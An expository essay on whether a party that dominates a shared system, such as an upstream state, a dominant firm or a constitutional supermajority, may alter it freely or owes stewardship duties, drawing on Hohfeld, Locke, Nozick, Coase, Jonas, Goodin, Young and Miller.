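# Stewardship or the right to alter: what a dominant party owes to those who share its system

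## Shared systems, dominant parties and the rights at issue

Stewardship is a duty to look after something for others as well as for oneself. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about who has this duty and how far it goes, and the disagreement matters most where one party can change something that many others depend on. A state near the source of a river can dam it. A firm that makes most of the sales in a market can set terms that its customers and rivals must accept, and a political party with enough seats can rewrite a country's constitution. Some writers hold that whoever controls a shared system may alter it as they see fit. Others hold that control brings duties towards everyone who depends on the system. A third group objects to domination, the condition of living under a power that can interfere at will, and would prefer that nobody had such control. These groups often misunderstand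 one another because the words "right", "power" and "control" each cover several relations.

### What makes a system shared and a party dominant

A shared system is a resource, network or institution that several parties depend on and none of them wholly owns. The dominant party can change the system without the others' agreement, and the others cannot easily stop it or leave. An alteration changes how the system works for everyone, unlike ordinary use or upkeep.

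A river that crosses a border is the simplest case. The United Nations' *Convention on the Law of the Non-navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1997), a framework treaty that took effect on 17 August 2014, defines a watercourse as a system of surface water and groundwater that forms a "unitary whole". The upstream state is the dominant party because it can hold water back, while the downstream state can neither move nor pass the shortage back upstream. Irrigating a field from the river is use, clearing silt from its channel is upkeep, and building a dam that controls how much water reaches the next country is alteration.

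Markets need a more careful test of dominance than rivers, where geography shows who is upstream. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids firms from abusing a dominant position. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) define dominance as economic strength that lets a firm act "to an appreciable extent independently" of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers. A market share of 50% or more, held over a sustained period, is normally enough evidence of dominance. The Commission considers dominance generally unlikely below 40%, though it can still find it where customers depend on the firm. A dominant firm owns its products, but nobody owns the market. Changing a product's colour is ordinary trading, but tying that product to a second one, so that rivals can no longer reach the second product's buyers,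 may change how the market works for everyone in it.

The European Commission also distinguishes dominance from market power. A firm either is or is not dominant in a given market at a given time, whereas market power comes in degrees. An enforcement authority needs a threshold for dominance because a legal duty begins there. A moral theory could set the threshold elsewhere, or use no threshold and let the duty grow with the power.

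In Hungary, a party with two thirds of the seats in the single-chamber parliament can amend the constitution or adopt a new one. *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) describes this as "domestically unlimited power". Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party used such a majority to pass a new constitution, rewrite the electoral system and reshape the judiciary (Fortune, *Hungary voted for complete change in regime*, 2026). In April 2026 the majority passed to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won 141 of 199 seats with the support of 53% of voters (ConstitutionNet, *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*). Two months later parliament adopted an amendment that bars Orbán from ever returning as prime minister (Telex, *Hungarian Parliament adopts amendment to Fundamental Law*, 2026). Unlike passing a budget, which is ordinary use of the constitution, changing who may hold office alters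 it, and the minority parties lack the votes to prevent such a change.

Unlike an upstream state, which stays upstream, a party that rewrites a constitution may later have to live under the new rules with its rival in charge, as Fidesz has in Hungary. This difference affects how much the powerful gain from restraint.

A system is not shared merely because people depend on it. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in his encyclopedia entry *Property and Ownership*, gives the example of a woman who owns a steel factory. Under private property, she may close it in her own interest, even if this has very grave effects on her workers and the town. Waldron contrasts this with common property, such as a park or a grazing ground, where rules secure fair access for all, and with collective property, where the community as a whole decides on the use. The factory has one owner, so it falls outside the definition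 of a shared system, however many people need it. Cases are harder when a party wholly owns the thing that gives it control, such as the dam, but owns only part or none of the system that the thing controls.

### Why "can" does not settle "may"

The standard vocabulary for these relations comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), he complained that lawyers used the word "right" for four different things, and he matched each with the position of the person on the other side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) restates his scheme in the form philosophers now apply to both moral and legal rights. In the table, A holds the right and B is the other party.

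| A's right | What it means | What B then has | On a river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | B has a duty to A to do something, or not to do it | A duty | The upstream state owes it to the farmers below to let the water pass |
| Privilege | A has no duty to refrain from the act | No claim that A refrain | The upstream state wrongs nobody by storing the water |
| Power | A can change A's own or B's rights and duties | A liability, meaning exposure to that change | The upstream state can bind itself by treaty to release water |
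| Immunity | B cannot change A's rights and duties | A disability, meaning the lack of a power | No law that the upstream parliament passes can cancel the farmers' treaty rights |

A claim and a privilege exclude each other when they concern the same act and the same two people. Hohfeld made this point against an English judge, Lord Bowen, who had described a trade dispute as a conflict between two rights: the plaintiffs' right to protection in their trade and the defendants' right to run their business as they thought best. The first was a claim and the second a privilege, and as far as the defendants had the privilege, the plaintiffs had no claim. Likewise, for any particular cubic metre of a river shared by two countries, either the downstream country has a claim that the upstream country let it through, or the upstream country has the privilege of keeping it, though both may have a right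 to the river in some loose sense.

Hohfeld also distinguished three meanings of "can": physical ability, legal power and privilege. He imagined a landowner who has promised Y not to sell his land to Z. The landowner is physically able to do whatever a sale requires. He also has the legal power to sell, so a sale would transfer the land to Z. But because of his promise, he lacks the privilege, as against Y, of using that power.

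An upstream state's control of a river is at first only a physical ability, because a closed sluice gate stops the water whatever the law is. Nothing about anyone's rights follows from this ability. A dominant firm's control combines economic strength with ordinary legal powers, such as the power to make or refuse contracts. The Hungarian majority is the harder case because the law itself confers its ability. Hungarians have constitutional immunities against a party with a bare majority, much as Americans are immune from a law of Congress that would make them kneel daily before a cross. But a party with two thirds of the seats can remove those immunities.

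Having the legal power to change a shared system does not settle whether its holder should use it. *Magyar's constitutional overhaul tests Hungary's path from Orbán era* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that after parliament passed further sweeping changes on 13 July 2026, supporters called them essential to restoring the rule of law, while critics warned of troubling precedents. The critics could accept that Magyar had the votes and still object. Some who welcomed the change of government had the same worry from the start. *Two-Thirds Majority Is Essential but Not Enough* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) called the majority an exceptional form of democratic authorization and saw a risk of repeating the concentrated, exclusionary lawmaking of the Orbán years.

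Someone could accept all of Hohfeld's distinctions and still believe that control brings a right to alter, so that whoever controls a river may do as they like with it. But that belief needs a further premise, because being able to alter the river doesn't by itself imply being permitted to.

The second step, from a permission to a duty on everyone else to stand aside, also needs a justification. In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a shrimp salad might tell a guest that he may eat it if he can, but refuse to promise that they won't hold on to the dish. Neither side wrongs the other, whether he gets the salad or they keep hold of the dish. Hohfeld found that judges missed this. In *Quinn v. Leathem*, Lord Lindley started from a man's liberty to deal with others, renamed it a right, and concluded that everybody had a general duty not to prevent its exercise. Hohfeld replied that whether such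 a duty should exist is a question of justice and policy, to be decided on its merits.

A right to alter is a moral or legal permission to make an alteration without the others' consent. In its simplest form it is a privilege, which means the farmers have no grounds for complaint against the dam but may still resist it by any permissible means, such as refusing to sell the upstream state the electricity it needs to build the dam. The upstream state also has a claim if the farmers must put up with the dam, and an immunity if no later treaty made without its agreement could take the permission away.

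### How much a duty can demand

Duties towards a shared system vary in strength. The weakest is a duty not to damage it, which a party can usually meet by leaving things as they are. A duty to maintain the system requires effort and money, because rivers silt up and dikes fail without anyone's fault. The strongest is a duty to run the system for others' benefit, which applies even to choices that harm nobody, such as whether to release stored water when crops need it or when electricity sells for most. A party under this duty is a fiduciary, someone who holds discretionary power over another's interests and must use it for that person's benefit.

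The United Nations convention contains examples of the first two. Article 7 imposes a duty of care by requiring states to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm to the other states on the watercourse, but it does not require them to guarantee that no such harm occurs. The working group that drafted the text added that harm counts as significant if it is more than trivial and objective evidence can establish it, even if it is not substantial. Articles 20 and 26 impose duties of maintenance, under which states must protect and preserve the river's ecosystems and use their best efforts to keep up dams and other works within their territory. No article requires an upstream state to run the river for its neighbours. Article 5 comes nearest, since it requires each state to take the others' interests into account, but the state may still weigh its own interests against theirs.

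Competition law imposes a narrower duty than stewardship. The European Commission says that a dominant firm has a "special responsibility" not to distort effective competition. A firm may lawfully become dominant through skill and ability, and it may continue to compete on the merits. Its responsibility is to avoid damaging the market, which does not include a general duty to manage the market for the good of competitors.

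Stewardship in the ordinary sense requires more than maintenance but less than a fiduciary's duty. A steward looks after the system for others as well as for itself, so it may give some weight to its own advantage, which a fiduciary must set aside.

### Stewards who alter what they hold

A dominant party can have both a right to alter a shared system and a duty, as its steward, to do so. Hohfeld observed that a privilege is consistent with a duty to do the same act. For example, a man who has contracted to walk onto his own land has both the privilege of entering it and the duty to enter. Similarly, suppose that a trustee holds a child's inheritance in the shares of one failing company, under terms that oblige him to preserve the inheritance's value. He may sell the shares without asking the child, and he probably must, because keeping them would breach those terms.

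Such a trustee lacks a free choice. In Hohfeld's terms, a free choice consists of two privileges, to do the act and not to do it, and the trustee here has only the first. An owner like the woman with the steel factory has both. Much of the argument between supporters of stewardship and supporters of a right to alter is about the second privilege, and about whose interests may determine how the dominant party uses the first.

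The law of rivers also treats alteration as something that care may require. Article 25 of the United Nations convention requires states to cooperate, where appropriate, in responding to needs and opportunities for "regulation", meaning hydraulic works or other continuing measures to alter, vary or control the flow. A dam that evens out floods and droughts alters a river thoroughly and may greatly benefit the people downstream. Supporters of Magyar's changes argue similarly when they describe rewriting a constitution as repairing it.

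### Two projects on one river

A simplified example lets the reader compare the positions on equal terms. An upstream party can hold back some or all of a river that downstream farmers depend on. It is considering two projects, neither of which compensates the farmers. The figures are all in the same unit of money, and everyone knows them in advance.

| | Upstream party | Downstream farmers | Both together |
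|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | +90 | −60 | +30 |
| Project B | +90 | −120 | −30 |

The upstream party earns 90 from either project, so it has no financial reason to prefer one to the other. The farmers lose 60 from A and 120 from B. Together, the two sides are therefore 30 better off under A and 30 worse off under B. If the upstream party paid the farmers between 60 and 90 under A, neither side would lose. No payment could achieve this under B, because the farmers' loss exceeds the upstream party's entire gain. In the example, the upstream party pays nothing and the farmers bear the whole loss.

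Anyone defending a position has to say, for each project separately, whether the upstream party may go ahead without the farmers' consent. If it may not, the farmers have a claim against it, and the defender must explain where that claim comes from. If it may, the defender must also say whether it is free not to go ahead, and what the farmers can still demand, whether that is advance notice, a part in the decision or the 60 they stand to lose.

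## The case that control includes the right to alter

On the most permissive view, the upstream party may build either of the two river projects without asking or paying anybody. The farmers may object or offer it money to stop, but they have no claim to the water.

Supporters of this view can argue that a party has a privilege to act whenever it has no duty not to, and that a duty must come from something such as a promise, a law or an earlier wrong. Having power over others does not by itself create a duty to them. A tall person has no duty to fetch things from high shelves for strangers merely because she can reach them. Likewise, the upstream party is free to build unless the farmers can show where a duty not to build comes from.

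Another argument is that someone has to decide. If every user of a river had to agree before anyone changed it, any one of them could block any change. John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689) argues that people would have starved in the middle of plenty if they had needed the consent of all mankind before eating an acorn. The party in control seems the natural one to decide, since it pays for the dam, repairs it and knows best how it works. The argument is strong when whoever decides also bears the loss from a mistake, but here the farmers below the dam bear all of it, and engineers who know the dam thoroughly may know little about the fields.

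### What ownership allows

Supporters often model the right to alter on ownership. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* of the 1760s set out the law of England, called property the "sole and despotic dominion" that one man claims over things, excluding everyone else. The phrase fits a right to alter, but it poorly describes the law Blackstone went on to explain. In *How Blackstone Became a Blackstonian*, Schorr (2009) examined the survey of some 500 pages that follows and found limits on owners throughout. Villagers could have a right to dance on a private field, and other people often held the right to hunt over a landowner's estate. A man who held land only for his lifetime possessed it but had no right to turn a meadow into pasture, because someone else had an interest in the land and would receive it after him.

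In his essay *Ownership* (1961), the legal philosopher Tony Honoré divided ownership into eleven incidents, or standard components, including the rights to possess, use and manage a thing and to take the income from it. He also included the liberty to "consume, waste or destroy" all or part of the thing, in a passage that Strahilevitz quotes in *The Right To Destroy* (2005). Honoré accepted that the law could restrict this liberty, but he thought a general duty to conserve things in the public interest might be inconsistent with the liberal idea of ownership. Another of his incidents is a duty not to use the thing harmfully.

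Defenders of the owner's freedom can accept a ban on harmful use without conceding that ownership carries duties. *Ownership, guardianship & stewardship or, Ownership, duty free*, a talk on the concept of ownership, takes this argument from Jeremy Waldron. Nobody may stab another person, whoever owns the knife, so the duty binds everyone and has nothing to do with ownership. The talk applies similar reasoning to an owner's duty to inspect dangerous property. Because an owner can keep other people out, they cannot check that her water heater won't explode, so she must check it herself. Her duty comes from the risk she imposes on them, and ownership as such gives her no duties.

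On this account, an owner may do as she pleases within the limits that bind everyone. The position is coherent, but it makes the right to alter depend on what counts as harm. Waldron's factory owner takes nothing that belonged to the town when she closes her plant. The upstream party argues that it likewise takes nothing from the farmers, who merely benefited from water that happened to run past them. The farmers reply that part of the water was theirs. A general duty not to harm can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about who was entitled to the water.

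Some limits on owners go further than a ban on harm. *The Stewardship Model of Necessity* (Graziano, 2023) discusses two American cases about boats in storms. In 1908 a Vermont court held that the owner of a private dock could not turn away boat owners who needed to moor there until the storm passed. Two years later a Minnesota court allowed a boat to stay at a dock but made its owner pay for the damage. Graziano thinks such rules make more sense if ownership resembles an office with duties. But necessity gives an outsider only temporary use of someone else's property, and no say over what its owner builds.

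### Destroying what one owns

A few early American courts, drawing on Roman law, reasoned that an owner who may destroy a thing may also do anything less drastic with it. If they were right, a right to destroy implies a right to alter, because destruction is the extreme case of alteration.

An owner's right to destroy property depends on what the property is. *The legal dimension of Cultural Property ownership* says that most legal systems leave owners free to destroy cultural artefacts, and argues for taking that freedom away. Owners face more obstacles to demolishing a building. *The Government's Right to Destroy* (2015) lists arson laws, historic preservation rules and zoning among them, and calls the right to destroy "disfavored" compared with the rights to use, exclude and transfer.

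Strahilevitz found American courts hostile to owners who want to destroy valuable things, and he wrote a qualified defence of their right to do so. He argues that destruction can serve good purposes. Burning letters protects privacy, and officials may write more candidly if they can destroy their papers. Some people destroy valuable objects to draw attention to a cause. He also thinks it would be enormously expensive to police what owners do with everything that might have cultural value.

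The main case against him comes from two scholars he was answering. Joseph Sax, in *Playing Darts with a Rembrandt* (1999), treats the collector of a great painting as its steward, with permanent duties to preserve it and to let scholars and the public see it. Edward McCaffery called the right "an embarrassment in Anglo-American law" and saw only one good reason to keep it, which is that owners rarely destroy anything lasting. Strahilevitz is more persuasive about letters and drafts, which people might never write if they could not burn them. Sax seems to concede part of this, since he would let artists and writers destroy their own work. The incentive argument is much weaker for an old master, because its painter is dead.

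Neither side of this debate supports a right to alter a shared system. Strahilevitz defends the right to destroy only for a sole owner and sets aside cases where one co-owner destroys shared property. A Louisiana judge wrote in 1880 that an owner may annihilate what belongs to him, "provided he harm no other". A right to destroy therefore implies a right to alter only where nobody else has a stake. The upstream party may own its dam outright and be free to demolish it, but not if doing so would flood the valley.

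### Locke's two limits

The upstream party owns the dam but still needs an argument for owning the water, and Locke offers one. He held that each person owns his labour, and that he comes to own something held in common by mixing his labour with it. Water from a shared fountain, for example, belongs to whoever draws it into a pitcher. He added that a man who encloses and farms land also benefits others, because a cultivated acre yields at least ten times as much as a wild one. An upstream party that builds a dam can likewise claim to have put labour into the river and made it more productive.

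Locke set two limits on what people may take in this way. Nobody may take more than he can use before it spoils, and there must be "enough, and as good left in common for others".

A dominant party can easily meet the first limit. Water that drives a turbine or irrigates a field has not spoiled. Locke also thought that the invention of money had allowed people, by common consent, to own more than they could use themselves. More importantly, the limit does not depend on what others would have done with the same water. Even Project B satisfies the ban on waste, as long as the upstream party uses all the water it holds back.

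The second limit is far harder to meet. Locke illustrated it with a man who injures nobody by drinking from a river, however much he swallows, because he leaves a whole river of the same water behind. The farmers do lose something, so the upstream party hasn't left them as much as they can use. Any party that dominates a system already in use has the same difficulty when its changes take something the others need. It can meet the limit only with changes that leave them as well supplied as before, such as storing floodwater that would otherwise run unused to the sea.

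Locke himself exempted land that people already shared under law. He wrote that nobody could enclose part of an English common without the consent of all the other commoners, because they held the land by agreement and because what remained would not be as good for them as the whole had been. The first reason doesn't apply to a river that no treaty covers, but the second does. The farmers have also put their own labour into the system, by digging ditches and planting fields that depend on the river's flow. Locke said that a newcomer should not meddle with what another person's labour has already improved.

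The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a weaker reading of the second limit in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He distinguished two ways one person's appropriation can leave another worse off. The other person may lose the chance to appropriate something himself, or lose the use of something he previously used for free. A strict limit forbids both kinds of loss, whereas Nozick's forbids only the second. Even then, the appropriator may go ahead if he compensates the others so that they are no worse off. Nozick thought a system of private property could usually pass this test, because people who find no land left to claim still gain from the wealth owners create.

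Even the weaker limit applies to the upstream party, because the farmers would lose water they already use. Project A becomes permissible if the upstream party pays them 60, but Project B doesn't earn enough to cover their loss. So Nozick, who gives owners more freedom than most philosophers do, would rule out both projects without compensation.

His theory gives more freedom to a party that created the system. Someone who takes the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes for a drink. But a researcher who invents a drug may sell it only on his own terms, because patients are no worse off than if he had invented nothing. The builder of a canal through dry land could make the same argument to the farmers along its banks. Their best reply is that they gave up other sources of water because the canal was there, so losing it now would leave them worse off than if nobody had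 built it.

### Absolute sovereignty on the Rio Grande

Between states, the view takes the form of absolute sovereignty over territory. In the 1890s Mexico complained that irrigation in the United States was depriving Mexican farmers of water from the Rio Grande. On 12 December 1895 the American Attorney General, Judson Harmon, advised the Secretary of State that Mexico had no legal basis for complaint. He reasoned that every nation was absolutely sovereign within its territory, and that the needs of people in Mexico could not oblige the United States to hold back its development. In Hohfeld's terms, the United States had the privilege of taking the water and Mexico had no claim that it refrain.

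Harmon relied on an 1812 Supreme Court case about a French warship in an American port. That case concerned a state's authority over things inside its borders, so it was weak support for the claim that a state may cause losses outside them. Mexico was sovereign too, and its farmers suffered the shortage on Mexican soil.

The United States nevertheless signed a convention with Mexico on 21 May 1906 and agreed to deliver water from the Rio Grande every year. Harmon's opinion had left room for this by treating any help for Mexico out of comity, or courtesy between nations, as a question of policy outside his department's responsibility. The convention kept that distinction, with the United States denying that it was conceding any legal basis for Mexican claims or setting any precedent. Someone who believes in absolute sovereignty can therefore regard the water as a gift, although Mexico had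 a claim to it once the treaty was in force.

*The Harmon Doctrine One Hundred Years Later* (McCaffrey, 1996) examines how the United States behaved during and after the dispute, and concludes that it never followed the doctrine. McCaffrey also doubts that the doctrine was ever part of international law. A state can hold a right that it chooses not to use, so restraint alone doesn't disprove Harmon's opinion. But customary international law grows out of what states do and accept as binding, so a doctrine that Harmon's own government did not follow has little basis in custom. The United States also had its own reasons to be cautious. It is downstream from Canada on the Columbia, where absolute sovereignty would have left it without a legal complaint. States later turned towards equitable use, under which each has a right to a fair share of the river.

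### What bargaining can settle

Some defenders of a right to alter concede that it can lead to losses but expect bargaining to prevent the worst of them. Their reasoning comes from the economist Ronald Coase. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he pointed out that either side can harm the other, since stopping a dam costs the upstream party money just as building it costs farmers downstream money. If the two sides can bargain freely and cheaply, they will settle on whatever is worth most to them together, whichever of them holds the right.

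If the upstream party has the right to alter, the farmers would pay up to 60 to stop Project A, but the upstream party would want at least 90, so A goes ahead. The farmers would pay up to 120 to stop Project B, and the upstream party would accept anything above 90. A payment between those figures stops B and leaves both sides better off than if it had gone ahead. If the farmers instead have the right to refuse, the upstream party can afford to buy their consent to A but not to B.

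| | Upstream party has the right to alter | Farmers have the right to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | Goes ahead: upstream party gains 90, farmers lose 60 | Goes ahead: upstream party pays farmers 60 to 90 |
| Project B | Does not go ahead: farmers pay upstream party 90 to 120 | Does not go ahead: nobody pays |

The river ends up in the same use under either rule, which suggests that a right to alter does no damage overall. But the farmers are much worse off under that right, because they lose at least 90 over Project B even though it never goes ahead.

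A party that can sell its restraint also has a reason to make threats. It might announce a dam it doesn't want, hoping the farmers will pay it to stop. *Saving Toby*, a legal comment, discusses a similar case in which the owners of a pet rabbit threatened to kill it unless strangers sent them money. Extortion laws mostly cover threats against other people's property, so the comment proposes a new offence of "extortionate destruction" that would still leave owners free to destroy things for legitimate reasons.

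Coase didn't think that bargaining was usually free. If 1,000 farmers who depend on a river would each lose 0.12 from Project B, for example, they could each pay slightly more than 0.09 to stop it and all come out ahead. But any one farmer does better by keeping his money while the others pay, because the water will reach his fields either way. If more than 250 of them hold out, the rest cannot raise 90 without paying more than they would lose from the project. Poor farmers may not have the cash. When the bargain fails, Project B goes ahead and the two sides together are 30 worse off.

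If each farmer had a veto, the upstream party would have to buy 1,000 separate consents to build Project A, and the last few farmers could each demand most of the gain. The project might then fail even though it is worth 30 to the two sides together. This is the best remaining argument for letting the dominant party decide, but it doesn't support the full view, because the upstream party could have the power to build Project A without unanimous consent and still owe the farmers the 60 they lose.

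The view establishes that an owner has a privilege to alter what she wholly owns, and that anyone who wants to stop her has to show a specific claim against her. In a shared system, however, the dominant party owns only its own part, such as the dam. It cannot assume that the others have no claim to the rest, because that is what they dispute.

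## The case that power itself creates responsibility

Supporters of a right to alter ask what could give the farmers a claim to the water. One answer is their dependence. The upstream party can ruin a harvest by closing a gate, and the farmers cannot prevent it. On this view, that is enough to give the upstream party a duty to them, even if it has promised nothing and nobody can show who owned the water.

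The tall person in the earlier example doesn't ordinarily have to fetch things from high shelves for strangers, which seemed to count against such a duty. But suppose a stranger is having a severe allergic reaction, the medicine is on the top shelf, and nobody else in the shop can reach it. She now has to get it down. Her height hasn't changed, but the stranger has far more to lose and nobody else to turn to.

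### Jonas, Goodin and Young

In his essay *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas asked whether nature might have a claim on human beings in its own right. He wrote that no earlier ethics had prepared people for such a "role of stewardship". His book *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) gives the full argument. Tibaldeo and Frogneux quote its opening thesis that technological power will end badly for human beings unless they adopt an ethics of self-restriction.

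Jonas held that every living thing has purposes, above all to go on living, and that these purposes have a value others must respect. Whatever can perish and lies within someone's power therefore has a claim on that person. His clearest example is a newborn baby, who will die without care. Moser (2016), in *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit*, describes this as a reversal of older theories, because Jonas requires the powerful to justify themselves to the vulnerable, while the older theories required subjects to justify themselves to God, a sovereign or the law.

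Jonas took the parent and the statesman as his two models. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* contrasts the parent's natural responsibility with the statesman's, which he chooses. The statesman's duty could therefore rest on his choice to take it on, while the parent's does not need such a choice. Jonas also denied that ownership settles whether an act is irresponsible. A man who gambles with his own fortune is reckless, but if he has a family to support, he acts irresponsibly even if he wins.

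The political theorist Robert Goodin reached a similar conclusion without Jonas's philosophy of life. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), he began with duties most people already accept, such as those between parents and children, doctors and patients, or business partners. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* describes the usual explanation, which is that people take on these special duties voluntarily, much as they make promises. Goodin thought vulnerability explained them better. A child, for example, never made a contract with anyone. *Parental Responsibility* quotes his view that society decides who will look after a child, usually the biological parents, but that the responsibility itself comes from the child's vulnerability.

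If vulnerability grounds the familiar duties to family and clients, those duties must extend to many other people, because they are just as vulnerable to one's choices. *The Vulnerability Principle* gives Goodin's general rule that agents acquire special responsibilities to protect others' interests to the extent that those others are specially vulnerable to the agents' choices or dependent on them.

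In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2006) used the clothing trade as an example of harm that has no single culprit. Shoppers buy cheap shirts, retailers look for low prices and factory owners compete for orders. Together they keep garment workers in bad conditions, though many of them break no rule. A liability model assigns responsibility to wrongdoers, so it leaves out most of these people. On Young's social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to the unjust process shares a responsibility to work with others to change it.

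Young offered four considerations for judging how much each party should do. A multinational brand has a large share of the responsibility because it has power over its suppliers. Shoppers have little power but are privileged by the process, since they get cheap clothes. The workers have the strongest interest in change, so they too share the responsibility. Unions, churches and shareholder groups have collective ability because they can already organise people.

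Jonas and Goodin argue that power over something vulnerable itself creates the duty. In Young's theory, the duty comes from contributing to an unjust process, and power affects only how much a contributor should do. On her model, a rich bystander with no part in the clothing trade has no responsibility for it, though he may have other duties to the workers.

### From "can affect" to "must protect"

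The three arguments overlap enough to set out as one:

1. A party's choices can damage or protect other people's interests.
2. Those interests matter morally.
3. The party can protect them at a reasonable cost, and the others cannot easily protect themselves.
4. Whoever can affect such interests in this way must protect them.
5. The party therefore has a duty to protect them.

Supporters of a right to alter reject the fourth premise, which takes the argument from "can affect" to "must protect". They can accept the first three and still say that sparing the farmers would be generous of the upstream party but not required.

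The example of the medicine supports the fourth premise, but other examples count against it. Suppose a village café survives only because one large family eats there every Sunday. If the family decides to eat at home, the café will close. Its owner's livelihood depends on their choice, and another lunch would cost them little. Yet they are free to eat at home, because the owner has no claim to their business.

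Dependence alone is therefore not enough to create a responsibility, and defenders of the view have to say which kinds of dependence do. They could answer that people have a claim to what they need to live and cannot get elsewhere. The café owner may find other customers or other work, while farmers without water may have neither a crop nor a buyer for their land. On that answer, a family growing its own food has a stronger claim than a company irrigating a golf course. Anyone who wants to protect both equally must appeal to an entitlement to the water, which the argument from dependence was meant to avoid.

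Jonas's own defence of the step depends on the claim that all purposive life has value, which is more than most readers will accept. A baby wants to live, and nearly everyone agrees that somebody should feed it, but they may agree because they value children rather than all purposive life. Few people feel a similar duty to a mosquito. Goodin's defence is stronger because he starts with duties his opponents accept. Vulnerability may not explain all of those duties, however, since most people think a promise is binding even when breaking it wouldn't harm the other person.

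### Causing a problem and dealing with it

A party may be responsible for causing a problem, for dealing with it, or for both. In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), the political philosopher David Miller called the duty to put a bad situation right "remedial responsibility" and asked who should have it. According to a thesis by Daniel Dzah, Miller's book *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007) names six factors that can connect a party to people in need.

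The party that causes harm can be different from the party to blame for it. In a hypothetical case, a mining company hides the weakness of a waste pond beside a river. A contractor who trusts the company's plans drills nearby, and the pond bursts into the water that farmers use.

| Factor | Whom it picks out | After the spill |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Whoever set the harm in motion | The contractor, who drilled the hole |
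| Moral responsibility | Whoever is to blame | The mining company, which hid the weakness |
| Outcome responsibility | Whoever must answer for the results of a decision, with or without blame | The mining company, which chose to store waste there |
| Benefit | Whoever gained from the events | The company's customers, who bought cheap metal |
| Capacity | Whoever is able to put things right | The upstream state, which has the only suitable pumps |
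| Community | Whoever has a special tie to the victims | The farmers' fellow citizens |

Capacity is the factor closest to power. *The Capacity to Aid* (Ballivian, 2019) quotes Miller's remark that the capacity principle mixes effectiveness with cost, and the person who can act most effectively may not be the one who can act at the least cost. The best swimmer on a beach seems to have the greatest responsibility to save a drowning child, but if she has a weak heart, a slightly slower swimmer should go instead. Similarly, an upstream state might be best able to prevent a flood downstream, but only by letting the water into one of its own towns. A city downstream could raise its walls at a far lower cost.

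Dzah reads Miller as giving the six factors equal weight. That helps little after the spill, because the factors point to at least five different parties. Miller still insists that one of them act because, as Thom Brooks quotes him, it is "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it. On Miller's theory, as Brooks notes elsewhere, a nation can therefore have a remedial responsibility without having caused the harm or deserved blame for it.

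### The burden on those who are able

The upstream state may reasonably complain about paying for a spill that it neither caused nor could have foreseen. If owning pumps creates a duty to use them, states that were careful enough to buy pumps bear costs that their careless neighbours avoid.

Miller's distinction allows the reply that the upstream state must start pumping because the farmers cannot wait, but may then bill the mining company. If the company is bankrupt, someone innocent has to bear the cost, and leaving it with the farmers is also a way of distributing it. Collins (2016), in *Distributing States' Duties*, considers how a state should divide such costs among its members and proposes that benefit, association, capacity or other grounds can "top up" a shortfall under certain conditions.

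The reply works well for emergencies but less well when the same party has to rescue others year after year, because the careless then have less reason to take precautions. A defender of the view should therefore allow the rescuer to demand precautions from those who repeatedly need help. None of this affects Projects A and B, because there the upstream party would cause the farmers' losses itself.

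### Where the duty stops

Goodin accepted that his principle widened people's duties considerably. He held that state welfare services are morally on a par with what people do for family and friends, and he extended the principle to foreigners and future generations. Since almost any choice affects someone, a party with a great deal of power might owe something to nearly everyone.

Goodin answered that the duty varies with the degree of vulnerability. A farmer who would lose his whole crop has a stronger claim on the upstream party than a shopper in a distant city who would pay slightly more for bread. The farmer's claim weakens if he could draw on another river or if other states could supply him. This ranks the claims but doesn't establish when the upstream party has done enough. The third premise is meant to set that limit by requiring only reasonable sacrifices, but people who agree on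 everything else may disagree about what is reasonable.

A wider problem with Young's model is that it excludes hardly anyone, because contributing to a global process is so common. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) tries to clarify what she meant by a connection, since the responsibility reaches even shoppers who do nothing morally wrong when they buy clothes. Young could reply that the responsibility is political and shared, so nobody has to correct the whole injustice alone.

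This objection helps a dominant party less than it helps an ordinary person. The farmers who depend on an upstream state's river are a limited group, they are highly vulnerable to its choices, and few others can help them. The limit of responsibility is unclear for a shopper deciding how much to do about distant factories, but an upstream state deciding whether to dry out the next valley is well within it.

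### Responsibility as a claim to more power

A party that must protect others may conclude that it needs more control to do so, and may also decide for itself what protection requires. This has a long history in world politics, where great powers have claimed special responsibilities since at least the early nineteenth century.

The Charter of the United Nations gave legal force to the claim that power creates responsibility. According to E-International Relations, the creation of the Security Council formalised the great powers' special rights and responsibilities. The Council has the main responsibility for international peace, and each of its five permanent members can veto its substantive decisions. Amendments to the Charter also require ratification by all five, so each can block changes to the system for which it accepted responsibility.

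In Beijing in 2009, President Barack Obama welcomed a Chinese role in which "a growing economy is joined by growing responsibilities". Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues (2012) observe in the *Introduction* to *Special Responsibilities* that he treated responsibility as increasing with material resources and tried to reassign it accordingly. A powerful state can therefore use this language to pass burdens to a rival as well as to claim authority for itself.

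In their view, capability alone cannot justify assigning special responsibilities, which should go to whoever can do most for the people most vulnerable to a global risk. They also argue that American power depends partly on whether other states accept it, and that this varies between nuclear weapons, climate change and finance. Acceptance offers some protection against abuse, though weak states may accept an arrangement because they have no better choice.

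Stephen Walt (2013), in a review of *Special Responsibilities*, pointed out that governments sometimes invoke a special role to exempt themselves from rules that weaker states must follow. He also doubted that responsibility explained much of what they did. The United States and Russia may have reduced their nuclear arsenals to save money and steady their relations, not because the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave them a special duty to disarm. Walt's doubts give weaker states a good reason not to rely on a theory of how great powers ought to behave, but they do not refute it, because they concern how great powers actually behave.

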